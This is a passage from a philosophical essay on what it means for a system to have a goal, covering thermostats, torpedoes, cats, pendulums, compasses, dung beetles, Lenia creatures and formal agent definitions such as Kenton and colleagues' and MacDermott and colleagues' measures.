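Supporters of the viability view can say that the bee's colony is also a self-maintaining system, and that the sting protects it. They can also say that behaviour which usually supports life keeps its goal even when it fails to do so. Barandiaran and Rama give the example of a bird migrating to a breeding ground that climate change has made unfit for survival. The bird is still trying to get there, although arriving will do it no good.

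Neither reply covers the hunger striker, who knows what refusing food will do, but Barandiaran and Rama's account might. They argue that behaviour maintains itself in its own way, separately from the body. A habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that support it. In their view, a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but a large web of habits that depend on one another can form an identity. Actions can then succeed or fail depending on whether they preserve that identity. Barandiaran and Rama describe someone at a party who goes to great trouble to find ginger ale and a particular glass. Thirst is only a small part of the reason, because the drink is also part of the person's identity. The hunger striker could likewise be preserving a political identity at the expense of the body.

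This makes the view more plausible as an account of people, but also weaker. "Viability" originally meant the limits of survival, which a physiologist can measure. If it now includes whatever keeps a person's identity intact, it is hard to think of a goal that would count against the view. Someone who wants to give up all their old habits and become a different person seems to have a goal that preserves neither body nor identity. One could say that this wish belongs to a deeper identity, but then we are inferring the identity from the goal it was supposed to explain.

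### Machines with nothing of their own to maintain

López-Díaz and Gershenson say that in a machine such as a thermostat, the sensors, the controlled variables and the standard of success all come from outside. They propose an index that captures part of this idea, although they intend it as a sign of agency and not of goal-directedness:

SCI = Σ W(i) · χ_internal(i) · χ_functional(i) / Σ W(i)

The sum runs over the system's "interpreters", the parts that turn a signal into a consequence, and W(i) is how much each one matters to viability. The functional term is 1 if disturbing the part disrupts control, and the internal term is 1 if the system makes or maintains the part. A thermostat's switch scores 1 on the functional term but, because a factory made it, 0 on the internal term. So even if we gave the switch some weight, the thermostat's index would be zero however well it controlled the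 room's temperature.

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence (2026)* applies similar reasoning to large language models. It argues that they have no standards of success of their own, because they learn by imitating patterns in human data and need external signals to evaluate their output. The claim about evaluation is stronger than the argument needs. A model could find a mistake in its own proof, and a supporter of the viability view could still say the model had nothing at stake in getting the proof right.

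Some machines have something at stake in a limited way. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low, which looks like Di Paolo's adaptivity, because the robot responds as it approaches a limit on its own activity. But a robot with a flat battery remains intact and can be recharged, while a starved cell falls apart. Di Paolo's followers require a system with goals to produce itself as well as regulate itself, and the robot only regulates itself. They could consistently say that a robot that also built and repaired its own parts would have goals.

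The torpedo is the most difficult machine for this view, because it destroys itself when it succeeds. Hitting a ship can't help the torpedo stay in existence, so the goal would have to belong to the navy. Barandiaran and Rama support this by arguing that failure typically has no consequences for a machine. When the torpedo misses, the navy, not the torpedo, loses something.

But the navy's goal and the torpedo's target can differ. Suppose the navy wants to sink an enemy warship, and the torpedo picks up the louder engine of a passing freighter. It turns when the freighter turns, and comes round again after a miss. Nobody wants it to hit the freighter, and doing so won't keep the torpedo in existence. The viability view explains why the torpedo gains nothing from the chase, but not what makes the freighter its target.

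## Must the system act because of what its action brings about?

We naturally say that the torpedo turns *in order to* hit the freighter. This implies that it turns because of what turning will bring about, not just that its turns lead to a hit. Perry thought that a device that merely compensates for changes never acts for this kind of reason, however reliable it is.

### Perry on stimulus and result

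In Perry's formula for automatic adjustment, E + R = C, the response (R) varies with the environment (E) and the result (C) stays constant. Suppose a draught cools a room by three degrees one day and five the next, and the furnace makes up the loss each time. The difference in the draught explains why the furnace supplied more heat on the second day. The result can't explain this, because it was the same on both days. In such systems, Perry wrote, "the response occurs because of the stimulus".

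For a response to occur because of its result, he argued, the result would have to be the independent variable. If M is some particular kind of result, the rule would have to be that

E + R occurs when it results in M, and otherwise does not occur.

Perry called behaviour automatic if one can deduce the response from the stimulus and a constant rule. He counted instincts as automatic, including the migration of birds. He accepted that natural selection could explain why birds have this instinct, since birds whose responses suit the seasons tend to survive, but each bird still sets off because the air has cooled.

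An act's result comes after the act, so how could it determine whether the act occurs? Perry answered in his 1918 paper "Docility and Purposiveness" that animals can learn ("docility" here means being teachable). In *Instinct and Purpose* (1920), the psychologist Edward Tolman explains Perry's view with an experiment by Edward Thorndike, who shut a hungry kitten in a box with food outside. The kitten squeezed, bit and clawed at everything until it happened to pull a loop of wire or lift a latch that opened the door. Over repeated trials, a cat gradually learns the successful act and drops the others.

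The box is the same on the tenth trial as on the first, so the box alone cannot explain why the cat now goes straight to the loop. The cat does so because pulling the loop opened the door on earlier trials and biting the bars did not. In this sense the cat pulls the loop because of what pulling it brings about, even though the cause is in the past.

A cat is not as automatic as a thermostat, because its next move depends on how its earlier acts turned out. A thermostat's response depends on the present temperature and its setting, whatever happened the last time the furnace ran. Someone who knew the cat's whole history and how its brain changes with experience could perhaps deduce its next move, but the deduction would have to mention the results of its earlier acts.

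### Trying without learning

Tolman thought Perry's criterion was too strict. He argued that the cat's behaviour would be purposive even if it never got out any faster, as long as it hit about on each trial until it got out. On his account, an inner condition such as hunger makes the animal ready for a class of acts. The animal tries these acts in varying order, and the condition lasts until one of them removes it. If the cat gives up from exhaustion, or becomes too frightened to eat, its purpose ends unfulfilled.

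Tolman applied this to instinct too. He quoted a description of a Brazilian bird building a nest in a zoo in 1915. The bird bit at the air, threw twigs out of the nest, fetched some of them back, and pulled part of the nest apart by tugging at a tangled twig, but eventually built a neat nest. The bird's behavior looks much less like a fixed response to a fixed stimulus than Perry's description of instinct suggests.

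Persistent and varied movement is not enough for having a goal. If someone shakes a marble in a box with a small hole in the side, the marble hits the walls in a varying order until it falls out. Tolman can exclude the marble because it has no inner condition that releases its movements and ends when it gets out. An ordinary thermostat has an inner condition that lasts until the room is warm, but it can perform only one act. Tolman's account therefore excludes the thermostat too, even though his requirements are weaker than Perry's.

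### Desire, belief and representation

A result can explain an act through the agent's expectation as well as through learning. Tolman describes a man trapped in a burning hotel. The man could rush about like the cat, but he might instead imagine going through a door, along a corridor and down the stairs to the street before he moves. He could do this without ever having escaped from a fire. In an earlier paper, Perry had provisionally defined purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with the agent's expectation.

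In his own account, published in 1950, Taylor held that behaviour is purposeful if the agent desires some future state and behaves in a way that it believes will bring that state about. The belief need not be conscious. Taylor said that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. He understood desire in a similarly broad way.

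This account explains why people do useless things on purpose. Someone who presses a dead light switch wants light and believes the switch will provide it. But if "belief" covers the man's unthinking reliance on his chair, it is hard to say what the word excludes. A bird that lands on a branch relies on the branch in much the same way. One might even say a thermostat relies on its furnace, and Taylor did not want to attribute beliefs to thermostats.

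Some defenders of the feedback approach require something less than beliefs and desires. As Tugby reports, the philosopher Fred Adams proposed in 1979 that a feedback system must contain a representation of its goal, such as the position of a thermostat's dial. Suppose the dial is at 30 degrees but the furnace can't heat the house above 22. The house always ends up at 22, but the dial gives us a reason to say the goal is 30.

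Tugby's main worry is whether anything as simple as a thermostat can literally represent a temperature. He suggests that a real representation needs intentionality, the property by which a thought is about something, and it is odd to credit a dial with that. Even if the dial does represent 30 degrees, nothing in the thermostat represents the fact that running the furnace warms the house. Taylor's agent needs both a goal and a belief about how to reach it, and the thermostat has at most the goal.

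### The empty mousehole

Scheffler's cat crouches at a hole from which no mouse ever comes. This is a problem for anyone who explains goals by signals from the goal, because if the hole is empty, there is no mouse to send them. According to Tugby, Taylor raised the problem of missing goals in 1950. The problem also arises when scientists search for a chemical element that does not exist. They may try one method after another, but none can be an alternative route to the element.

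Perry's account works quite well for an experienced cat, which waits at this hole because waiting at other holes led to real mice. A kitten on its first hunt has no such history. Taylor could say that the kitten wants a mouse and believes that one may come out, and Adams could say that it has some inner representation of a mouse. Both would then need to explain what makes the kitten's inner state about mice, when no mouse has ever caused it.

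Another reply is that the goal depends on what the animal *would* do. Tugby takes from Scheffler the example of a dog that is trapped in a cave and paws at the door. Even if nobody ever opens the door, the dog would leave if somebody did. But suppose it is freezing outside. When the door opens, the dog feels the cold on its nose and decides to stay, even though it was trying to get out a moment earlier. One could require that the dog's goal not change when the door opens, but then the definition of a goal would mention goals.

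Tugby compares this with a difficulty about dispositions, such as being fragile or soluble. A live wire is disposed to pass current to a conductor that touches it. In an example from the philosopher C. B. Martin, a machine cuts the power at the instant of contact. No current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, but the wire is live until then. David Lewis tried to repair definitions of dispositions in terms of what would happen by specifying that the thing keeps the relevant inner property for long enough. This doesn't help when something outside interferes without changing the inner property. Uranium above its critical mass is disposed to produce a chain reaction, but boron rods can absorb the radiation and prevent it. Similarly, strange shadows could make a hawk miss its prey every time without changing anything in the hawk.

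Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness as a kind of disposition, or power, instead of defining goals by what would happen. Just as a glass in a well-packed crate is fragile even if it never breaks, a cat can be directed at catching a mouse even if no mouse appears. The counterfactuals are then usually true *because* the cat is goal-directed, and an occasional false one does not count against the account. He restricts goal-directedness to the powers of complex systems that are plastic and persistent, though he acknowledges that if the threshold is low, most or even all powers might qualify. He also admits that it is unclear how there could be a power to do something impossible, which matters for the case of the scientists and their element.

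This explains how a goal can exist without being reached, but it does less to explain which goal the cat has now. A cat has the power to catch mice even when it is asleep on a sofa, and the cat crouching at the hole also has the power to drink cream. We still need to explain why the crouching cat is after a mouse. Tugby could say that crouching is an early stage in exercising the power to catch mice, not the power to drink cream. But to tell which power the cat is exercising, we would need to know what keeps it at the hole.

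### Changing what an action does

We can test whether the cat's goal in waiting is the mouse or the cream by changing what the waiting leads to. The cat would presumably stop waiting at the hole if mice stopped using it and the cat had time to learn this, but it would go on waiting if its owner stopped serving cream. This makes the mouse a better candidate for the goal than the cream, although the cat would go after either.

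In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent if it would choose a different price on learning that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

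Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose the mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability p, and the cheese is on the right with probability q. If p is 0.75 and q is 0.9, the mouse has a 0.7 chance of getting the cheese by choosing right and a 0.3 chance by choosing left. If q drops to 0.1, the two chances swap and the mouse should choose left. They also swap if q stays at 0.9 but p drops to 0.25, because the mouse then usually slips the wrong way. A mouse that learns about these changes through repeated trials, and changes its choice accordingly, meets the definition.

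Kenton and colleagues also have a test for telling goals from means. Suppose the chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, so its position must have mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The answer depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. If the model also included the mouse's hunger, the cheese might turn out to be a means too.

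This comes close to meeting Perry's demand that the result be the independent variable, because the experimenter varies the result of an action and checks whether the action changes.

### The rewired thermostat

Suppose it is 10 degrees outside, and a thermostat set to 20 controls a furnace that can keep the house up to 15 degrees warmer than the air outdoors. Someone replaces the furnace with an equally powerful cooler without changing the wiring. The thermostat now runs the cooler whenever the house is below 20, so the temperature inside falls to −5. Without the thermostat, the house would have stayed at 10. Kenton and colleagues point out that an existing thermostat will not adapt to such a change, so by their definition it isn't an agent.

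A learning controller in the same house could occasionally try the opposite setting and keep whichever one brought the temperature closer to 20. It would soon learn that running the cooler in a cold house moves the temperature further from 20, and would leave it off. The house would then settle at 10 degrees, the best the controller can do in that weather. In summer, with 30 degrees outside, it would learn to run the cooler whenever the house was too warm, and could hold the temperature at 20. Its policy has reversed because the effect of its action has reversed, so it is an agent. The target of 20 degrees is built into the way it learns, not something it has learned.

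Kenton and colleagues do not discuss pendulums, and it is hard to say what a pendulum's action would be. The best candidate is probably the torque that gravity exerts on it at each angle. We cannot change the effect of this torque so that a pull to the left moves the bob to the right. A heavy flywheel on the pivot would make the same torque move the bob more slowly, but the bob would still come to rest at the bottom, so even a system with the goal of getting there might have no reason to change its policy.

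The powered rod described earlier, whose sensor and motor make it swing exactly like a pendulum, allows a fairer test. If someone reverses the motor's connections, the rod moves away from its old resting position and settles pointing in the opposite direction. It would do the same on the hundredth trial as on the first. An ordinary pendulum doesn't adapt either, because the torque on it depends on its weight, length and angle, not on the results of earlier swings.

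So the pendulum and the ordinary thermostat don't meet the definition. It covers only systems that are adaptive in the modifiable sense, and a thermostat's ability to compensate for disturbances doesn't qualify it. Dickinson's requirement that an animal can learn when a reward comes to depend on a different action is much the same test.

Passing this test may also involve a kind of representation. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes a doctor who adapts treatment when a disease becomes more or less common. An observer who changes the disease states and watches how the treatment policy adapts can work out how likely each state is and which states cause which, without observing the diseases directly. In simulations with randomly chosen causal structures, this method recovered the structure with high accuracy even when the doctor's choices were some way from optimal. A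 system that adapts well to many such changes must therefore have information about what causes what, which is roughly what Taylor's "belief" was meant to supply. But the learning controller needs very little of this information, and gets it only by trying things after the change.

### Does the designer count as part of the system?

If the thermostat's designers had known that it would control a cooler, they would have wired it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. They say the same about reinforcement learning, in which a computer program learns a policy from rewards. The training process is an agent, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. The trained policy in general is not an agent, since it no longer adapts. They conclude that simple agents often get much of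 their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

That seems to explain why thermostats are useful, but it is a poor reason to say that the thermostat has a goal. A manufacturer who found that coats were getting heavier would make stronger coat pegs. A coat peg together with its maker therefore also passes the test, but nobody would say that the peg has a goal.

Including the creators also gives the wrong answer about the torpedo chasing the freighter. The navy would redesign the torpedo to hit enemy warships better, so the goal of the navy and torpedo together is to sink warships. Rosenblueth and Wiener made a related point in 1950, that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. If we leave the navy out, the torpedo is not an agent, because it would keep turning away from the sound if its rudder controls were reversed. Either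 way, the definition doesn't make the freighter anyone's goal. If the torpedo is nevertheless pursuing the freighter, then Kenton and colleagues have defined something narrower than having a goal.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a definition of an agent that doesn't depend on how the system was created. A POMDP is a problem in which one must choose actions without directly observing the state of the world. A machine counts as an agent if one can consistently interpret its inner states as beliefs about such a problem and its outputs as solutions to it. The problem need not match the machine's actual surroundings, so one might interpret the rewired thermostat as acting sensibly on a false belief that it still controls a furnace. Taylor would say something similar about the person pressing a dead light switch, but under this definition failing to adapt no longer counts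 against being an agent.

Even without its creators, a frozen policy can sometimes adapt. Suppose a program is trained in thousands of mazes, in half of which the steering is reversed. It learns to make a test move at the start of each maze and to swap left and right if it goes the wrong way. Nobody changes the program after training, but it still corrects for reversed steering in every new maze. Its complete rule, which takes account of everything that has happened in the maze so far, stays the same, but its response to a given view of the maze changes. The same could be true of Thorndike's cat, if the way its brain learns stays fixed while its response to the box changes. It would therefore be unfair to deny that the program adapts because its complete rule is fixed, since that reason could also rule out the cat.

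### What the demand excludes

If goals require modifiable behaviour, a mammal's kidneys do not have the goal of keeping its blood at 90 per cent water unless they can learn. A bacterium that swims to sugar by a fixed rule also does not have the goal of reaching it, although it might starve if it didn't. A bird that migrates purely by instinct has no goal either, even if it flies around storms and corrects for side winds.

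Treating natural selection as the birds' creator would not restore the goal we expected. If flying south stopped helping birds to reproduce, selection would eventually stop favouring it, however warm the south remained. By the test for telling goals from means, warmth would be only a means, and the goal would be reproduction. That may explain why the species migrates, but it doesn't seem to explain where a particular bird is going.

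How many organisms the demand excludes is partly an empirical question. Tolman later moved closer to Perry. According to a review of his 1932 book *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men*, he defined purpose by persistence and docility together, and held that experiments could show both in *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism. If he was right, the demand would exclude fewer simple organisms than one might expect, though it would still exclude any that cannot learn.

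The demand is harder to defend for an animal that temporarily cannot learn. Suppose a drug stops a cat from forming new memories and changing its habits, but leaves it alert and hungry. Shut in Thorndike's box, the cat claws at the bars, tries the gaps and pushes at the door, then runs to the food when the latch happens to lift, but it will be no better at escaping the next day. Perry could say that the cat's purpose comes from what it learned before, but a newborn animal given the same drug would have no earlier learning, and it could still struggle to get free. Tolman's account fits these cases better, because the cat's hunger keeps it trying one thing after another until something works.

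Perry thought it more important to distinguish the principles than to label them, so he would not have minded much if others called such behaviour purposive. His distinction between responding to a stimulus and responding to the results of one's actions is real, and it groups the learning controller with the cat and the ordinary thermostat with the pendulum. But the drugged cat seems to have a goal without being able to learn, so modifiability is better seen as a mark of one kind of goal-directed behaviour than as a requirement for having any goal.

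## Do pendulums and compasses have goals after all, or only for an observer?

Every condition considered so far either admits something that seems to have no goal or excludes something that seems to have one. Perhaps no sharp line separates things that have goals from things that don't. One could then accept that pendulums and compasses have goals, though only to a low degree, or say that whether a thing has a goal depends on how someone chooses to describe it.

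### Fields that guide the things inside them

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, accept that a ball rolling around in a bowl is goal-directed. According to their field theory, a thing behaves persistently and plastically because it lies inside a larger structure that steers it. For example, the sound of a ship can guide a homing torpedo to the ship from anywhere the sound reaches, even after whales have drawn the torpedo off course.

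McShea and Babcock use "field" broadly, to include gravity, magnetism, sunlight, chemical gradients in an embryo and even advertising. A field can also be solid. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) gives the example of a lake's sloping bank, which directs rain into the lake wherever it lands on the slope.

Babcock and McShea's most striking case is the dung beetle, which rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line, before other beetles can steal it. Researchers found that the beetles steer by the Milky Way. Beetles fitted with small shields that hid the sky became disoriented, while those that could see the galaxy kept to straight lines. Babcock and McShea conclude that nobody can explain the beetle's path by its nerves and muscles alone. They accept that such mechanisms are crucial, but add that "it is always and only the field that directs".

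The Milky Way gives a beetle a fixed reference but can't determine which way the beetle goes, because two beetles leaving opposite sides of a pile would travel in opposite directions under the same Milky Way. Something in each beetle has to set its course. The ball in the bowl is different, because gravity and the slope determine which way it rolls.

Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, use field theory to reject Aristotle's distinction between things like beds and coats, which get their ends from a craftsman, and animals and plants, which have a source of change within themselves. On field theory, every goal-directed thing gets its direction from outside. This includes the cells of an embryo, since the gradients that guide them are outside each cell, though inside the embryo.

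McShea and Babcock discuss sea turtles, which use the earth's magnetic field to find the beach where they hatched, but they do not discuss compass needles. A needle lies in the same field and returns to north from any angle, so it should count as goal-directed too. A pendulum should count for the same reason as the ball. A mechanical watch does not count because it cannot correct itself, though a watch that receives the time from a phone can.

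McShea and Babcock think that how goal-directed a thing is depends on how many levels of structure are nested inside it, each guiding the next, and on how many such hierarchies it has side by side. The ball has no relevant structure inside it. A bacterium following food has a little. The beetle has a deeply nested system for navigation and others for finding mates, avoiding obstacles, growing and repairing itself. They even write that the ball "wants" to reach the bottom, using quotation marks to acknowledge how much simpler the ball is than a person, not to signal a metaphor.

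When heat jostles an atom in a steel ball, forces from its neighbours return it to its place, which looks like the work of a guiding field inside the ball. McShea and Babcock can leave these forces out as not "relevant", because they don't help to guide the ball to the bottom. But then we have to decide what the ball's goal is before we count its levels.

### How persistent is a compass needle?

Lee and McShea propose to measure degrees from behaviour instead of structure. Their formula for persistence is

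P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

N is the number of moves the observer counts, G is the number that go towards the goal, and R is the proportion that would go towards it by chance. Random movement scores 0, and a thing that always moves towards its goal scores 1. Plasticity is

Q = 1/S

where S is the extra distance the thing travels for each extra unit of distance between its starting point and the goal. A thing that goes straight to its goal scores 1.

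They applied these measures to *E. coli* bacteria in a channel with a chemical that attracts them at one end. In one stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3 per cent) went towards the chemical. Chance would give 50 per cent, so the persistence was about 0.045, and it was similar in most of the channel. The plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where they drew the finishing line.

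They also asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by touching the plate with one finger, and repeated this 40 times. When the finger was between about 7.5 and 10 centimetres from the source, 85 of 120 moves (71 per cent) went towards it, compared with 44 per cent expected by chance. The person's persistence was therefore 0.48, and their plasticity was 0.18. The bacteria were less persistent than the person but more plastic. Lee and McShea warn against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison because the two set-ups were so different, but they take it as a sign that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components.

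One can also work out a score for a compass needle. The needle that Lazarus and Trélat mounted between coils overshoots north a few times before it settles. For small swings, the fraction of the time that such a needle spends moving towards north is

1 − arccos(ξ)/π

where ξ measures the friction. With their value of 0.3, the fraction is about 0.6. Since chance would give 0.5, the needle's persistence is about 0.19, more than four times that of the bacteria. If the observer stops counting when the needle first reaches north, as Lee and McShea did when the person reached the heat, the needle scores a perfect 1.

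A compass needle ranks below a bacterium when judged by nested levels but above it when judged by persistence. This is a problem for anyone who says that a compass has a goal only to a low degree. It doesn't show that the measures are faulty, because they were designed for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they have no threshold above which a thing counts as having a goal.

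The scores also depend on what the observer wants to know. Lee and McShea consider a bacterium that seeks both light and food. Someone studying its search for food has to correct for the effect of the light, and vice versa.

### Attractors far from equilibrium

Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, proposes a different account, in which a goal is a certain kind of attractor, a concept from the mathematics of dynamical systems. *Attractors*, from Principia Cybernetica Web, defines an attractor as a region of a system's possible states that the system can enter but not leave, and that contains no smaller region of the same kind. The attractor's basin is the set of states from which the system ends up there. On this account, a system is persistent because a disturbance that leaves it inside the basin does not stop it from reaching the attractor, and plastic because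 it reaches the attractor from many starting points.

A pendulum coming to rest is a standard example of a system reaching an attractor. To avoid attributing a goal to it, Heylighen requires the attractor to be far from thermodynamic equilibrium, which means that energy must keep flowing through the system to maintain the attractor. A living cell meets this requirement, but a pendulum hanging at rest does not. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) quotes his reason, which is that a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl does not show "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness".

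The restriction also excludes the compass needle, but it does not seem to exclude the pendulum of a running clock. A falling weight or a spring gives this pendulum a small push on each swing, which replaces the energy lost to friction. After a gentle knock, its swings return to their usual width, but a hard knock can push it out of the basin and stop the clock. So the clock would have a goal, but it would be a steady swing, not the right time.

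A candle flame also needs a flow of energy, and it recovers its shape after a gust. Perry denied that the flame does anything to counteract the gust, so some systems meet Heylighen's requirement but not Perry's.

### Moving patterns in Lenia

Cool and colleagues think that Heylighen's restriction also excludes too much. They studied Lenia, a simulated world on a grid of cells, each with a value between 0 and 1. At every step, the program takes a weighted average of the values around each cell and uses it to raise or lower that cell's own value:

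new value = old value + Δt · G(U)

U is the weighted average, G is a fixed rule for growth and decay, and Δt is the size of the step. The program then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. The rule does not specify any larger pattern, but some starting arrangements produce what researchers call creatures, which are compact patterns that keep their shape as they travel across the grid.

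Cool and colleagues hid parts of the grid. Cells near a hidden region took their average from the visible cells only, which disturbed, and could destroy, any creature that came close. The team placed four kinds of creature in ten environments, started each one facing in 360 different directions, and ran the simulations for 2,000 steps. Three of the four kinds tended to avoid the hidden regions, although nobody had designed them to. The Orbium, which survived longest, began to turn before its body reached the region. Another kind often travelled along the edge. A third sometimes collapsed into a pulsing shape and came out moving in the opposite direction. The fourth usually died when it met a hidden region.

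To find out why, Cool and colleagues placed a hidden three-by-three patch of cells at each point on each creature's body. A patch on one side made the creature turn toward the other. The patches that caused the largest turns tended to lie next to patches that destroyed the creature. Large turns also happened only when the creature took a long time to recover and became badly distorted on the way.

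They explain this by treating the creature's shape as an attractor that leaves its direction of travel free. After a disturbance, the creature returns to its old shape but may head in a new direction. Similarly, a marble flicked in a level gutter settles back at the bottom, but perhaps further along. In three of the Lenia creatures, the new direction tends to lead away from the source of the disturbance.

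Cool and colleagues suggest that the goal of a creature in Lenia may be to persist as a recognisable pattern. Under Heylighen's restriction, these creatures would have no goal however they behaved, because Lenia has no obvious equivalent of energy. Cool and colleagues would prefer a single scale that ranks systems by the complexity of their attractors, with the ball in a bowl at the bottom. They have not constructed such a scale and leave open whether it is possible.

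Heylighen could reply that the creatures need energy because the computer running them uses electricity, but simulating a marble in a bowl would use electricity too, so this can't explain why a Lenia creature might have a goal when the marble has none. The creatures are a good reason to doubt that having a goal depends on using energy, but a weaker reason to accept that marbles have goals. One could replace Heylighen's restriction with a requirement that the system continually remake its own pattern, which a Lenia creature does and a marble does not.

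### Would the concept still distinguish anything?

Nagel thought that if every equilibrium system had a goal, nearly every process would have one. Bedau quotes him as saying that the concept "would not be differentiating, and would therefore be superfluous".

One reply to Nagel is that goal-directedness comes in degrees. Every object has a temperature, but it is still useful to know which objects are hot. McShea and Babcock add that accepting simple cases lets scientists study how complex goal-directed systems developed from simple ones when life began, instead of assuming that goals appeared all at once. The reply is fair if some scale puts the cases in a sensible order. Persistence is not such a scale, because the compass needle scores so well on it. The number of nested levels might be one, but McShea and Babcock illustrate it with diagrams and do not report counts for real systems.

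They could also say that not everything passes their test. A thrown ball, for example, does not return to its original path after a gust blows it off course. But if we take the ground as its goal, the ball is as persistent and plastic as the rain on the lake's bank, because it will land from any ordinary height and in almost any wind. The ball fails the test for one particular end, and it is hard to think of many processes that would fail for every end one could propose.

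Bedau's own objection concerns faults. Suppose a thermostat's sensor reads five degrees too high. With the dial at 20, the thermostat keeps the room at 15 and returns it there after every disturbance. If goals are whatever states a system persistently returns to, the thermostat's goal is 15 degrees and it is working perfectly. Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree doesn't help, because the faulty thermostat may hold 15 degrees as firmly as a working one holds 20.

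One could accept that the thermostat's goal is 15 degrees and call it faulty because its owner needs something else from it. This explanation seems right for a compass. If someone puts a lump of iron beside it, the needle settles in a new direction but still lines up with the magnetic field around it, and only the navigator has a problem. The explanation is less convincing for an animal. If a magnet on a bird's head made it fly steadily out to sea, we would still want to say that the bird was trying to reach its breeding ground.

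### Goals relative to a frame

The ball has one goal if we consider its path and another if we consider the ground. Perhaps, then, we should say how we are describing a thing before we ask whether it has a goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach to agency in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They say someone has to choose where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in its behaviour count as adaptation before deciding whether it has agency. They call such a set of choices a reference frame and argue that the choices are arbitrary.

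The argument about goals is that any behaviour fits some goal. Abel and colleagues point out that one could say even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The argument also has a mathematical form. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour look for a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, on which the behaviour would be the best possible. A function that scores every outcome zero always qualifies, because no other behaviour could score higher. So behaviour alone can't determine the reward function, and researchers have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple functions.

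For adaptivity, Abel and colleagues draw on a 1963 paper by Lotfi Zadeh, who argued that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so what matters is what it is adaptive to. A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if its rule has to change. A pendulum can also be described as adaptive in the first sense, because the torque on the bob changes with its angle, but not in the second, because the law relating torque to angle stays the same.

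This is a good reason to say which sense of "adaptive" we mean, but it doesn't make the answer arbitrary. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track, and both statements are true whatever anyone thinks. Likewise, the pendulum's behaviour in a steady wind counts against calling it adaptive in the compensating sense, and it isn't adaptive in the modifiable sense because it doesn't learn. Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof for later work.

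The broken thermostat also shows that some descriptions are worse than others. Suppose its dial has jammed at 20 degrees but it still switches the furnace on and off. If someone opens a window, the room stays at about 20 degrees. Now suppose instead that the furnace is stuck at a constant output, which happens to keep the room at 20 degrees on a mild day. If someone opens a window, the room gets cold, so someone who says that this second device has the goal of 20 degrees will make a wrong prediction. They could make the description fit by changing the goal to running the furnace at exactly this rate, but that only repeats what the furnace does.

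### Where the observer draws the border

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues from physics that the observer matters. A goal-directed system gets from many possible starting states to a few final ones, so the final state no longer shows where the system began. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so the information about the start must have gone somewhere. Samengo concludes that behaviour is goal-directed only if the observer draws the system's border so that this information lies outside it.

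Her example is James Clerk Maxwell's imaginary demon, which controls a door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, until all the gas is on the left. An observer who looks only at the gas could say that it wants to shrink. But the demon has to remember where the molecules were. If the observer includes the demon and its memory in the system, no information has been lost and there is no goal.

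The same reasoning applies to a pendulum. A bob released from ten degrees or from twenty comes to rest in the same place, so its resting position does not show the starting angle. The difference has gone into slight movements and warming of the air and the pivot. By Samengo's definition, the bob has a goal if we leave the air out, but the bob and the air together have none.

An animal taken together with everything it affects would have no goal either, so this can't distinguish the animal from the pendulum. The argument also doesn't show that the observer creates the process. The gas moves to the left wherever anyone draws the border, and Samengo herself says that life evolves whether or not observers interpret it.

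### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a formal measure in which a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that one can predict its decisions by assuming that it is trying to bring that outcome about. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores high, and a mouse that turns left and right at random gets the minimum.

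Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reply that no such measure can be objective. If a black hole replaced the cheese and pulled the mouse in whichever way it turned, the mouse would reach it just as well by moving randomly as by moving in any other way. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it can't affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether this applies to the black hole depends on how one sets up the model. They also ask whether the mouse's goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and one can keep adding details to the goal indefinitely.

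They doubt that looking inside a system would help identify its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but it did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that systems can realise the same goal in too many ways for anyone to identify it from their internal states. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a model fits a system.

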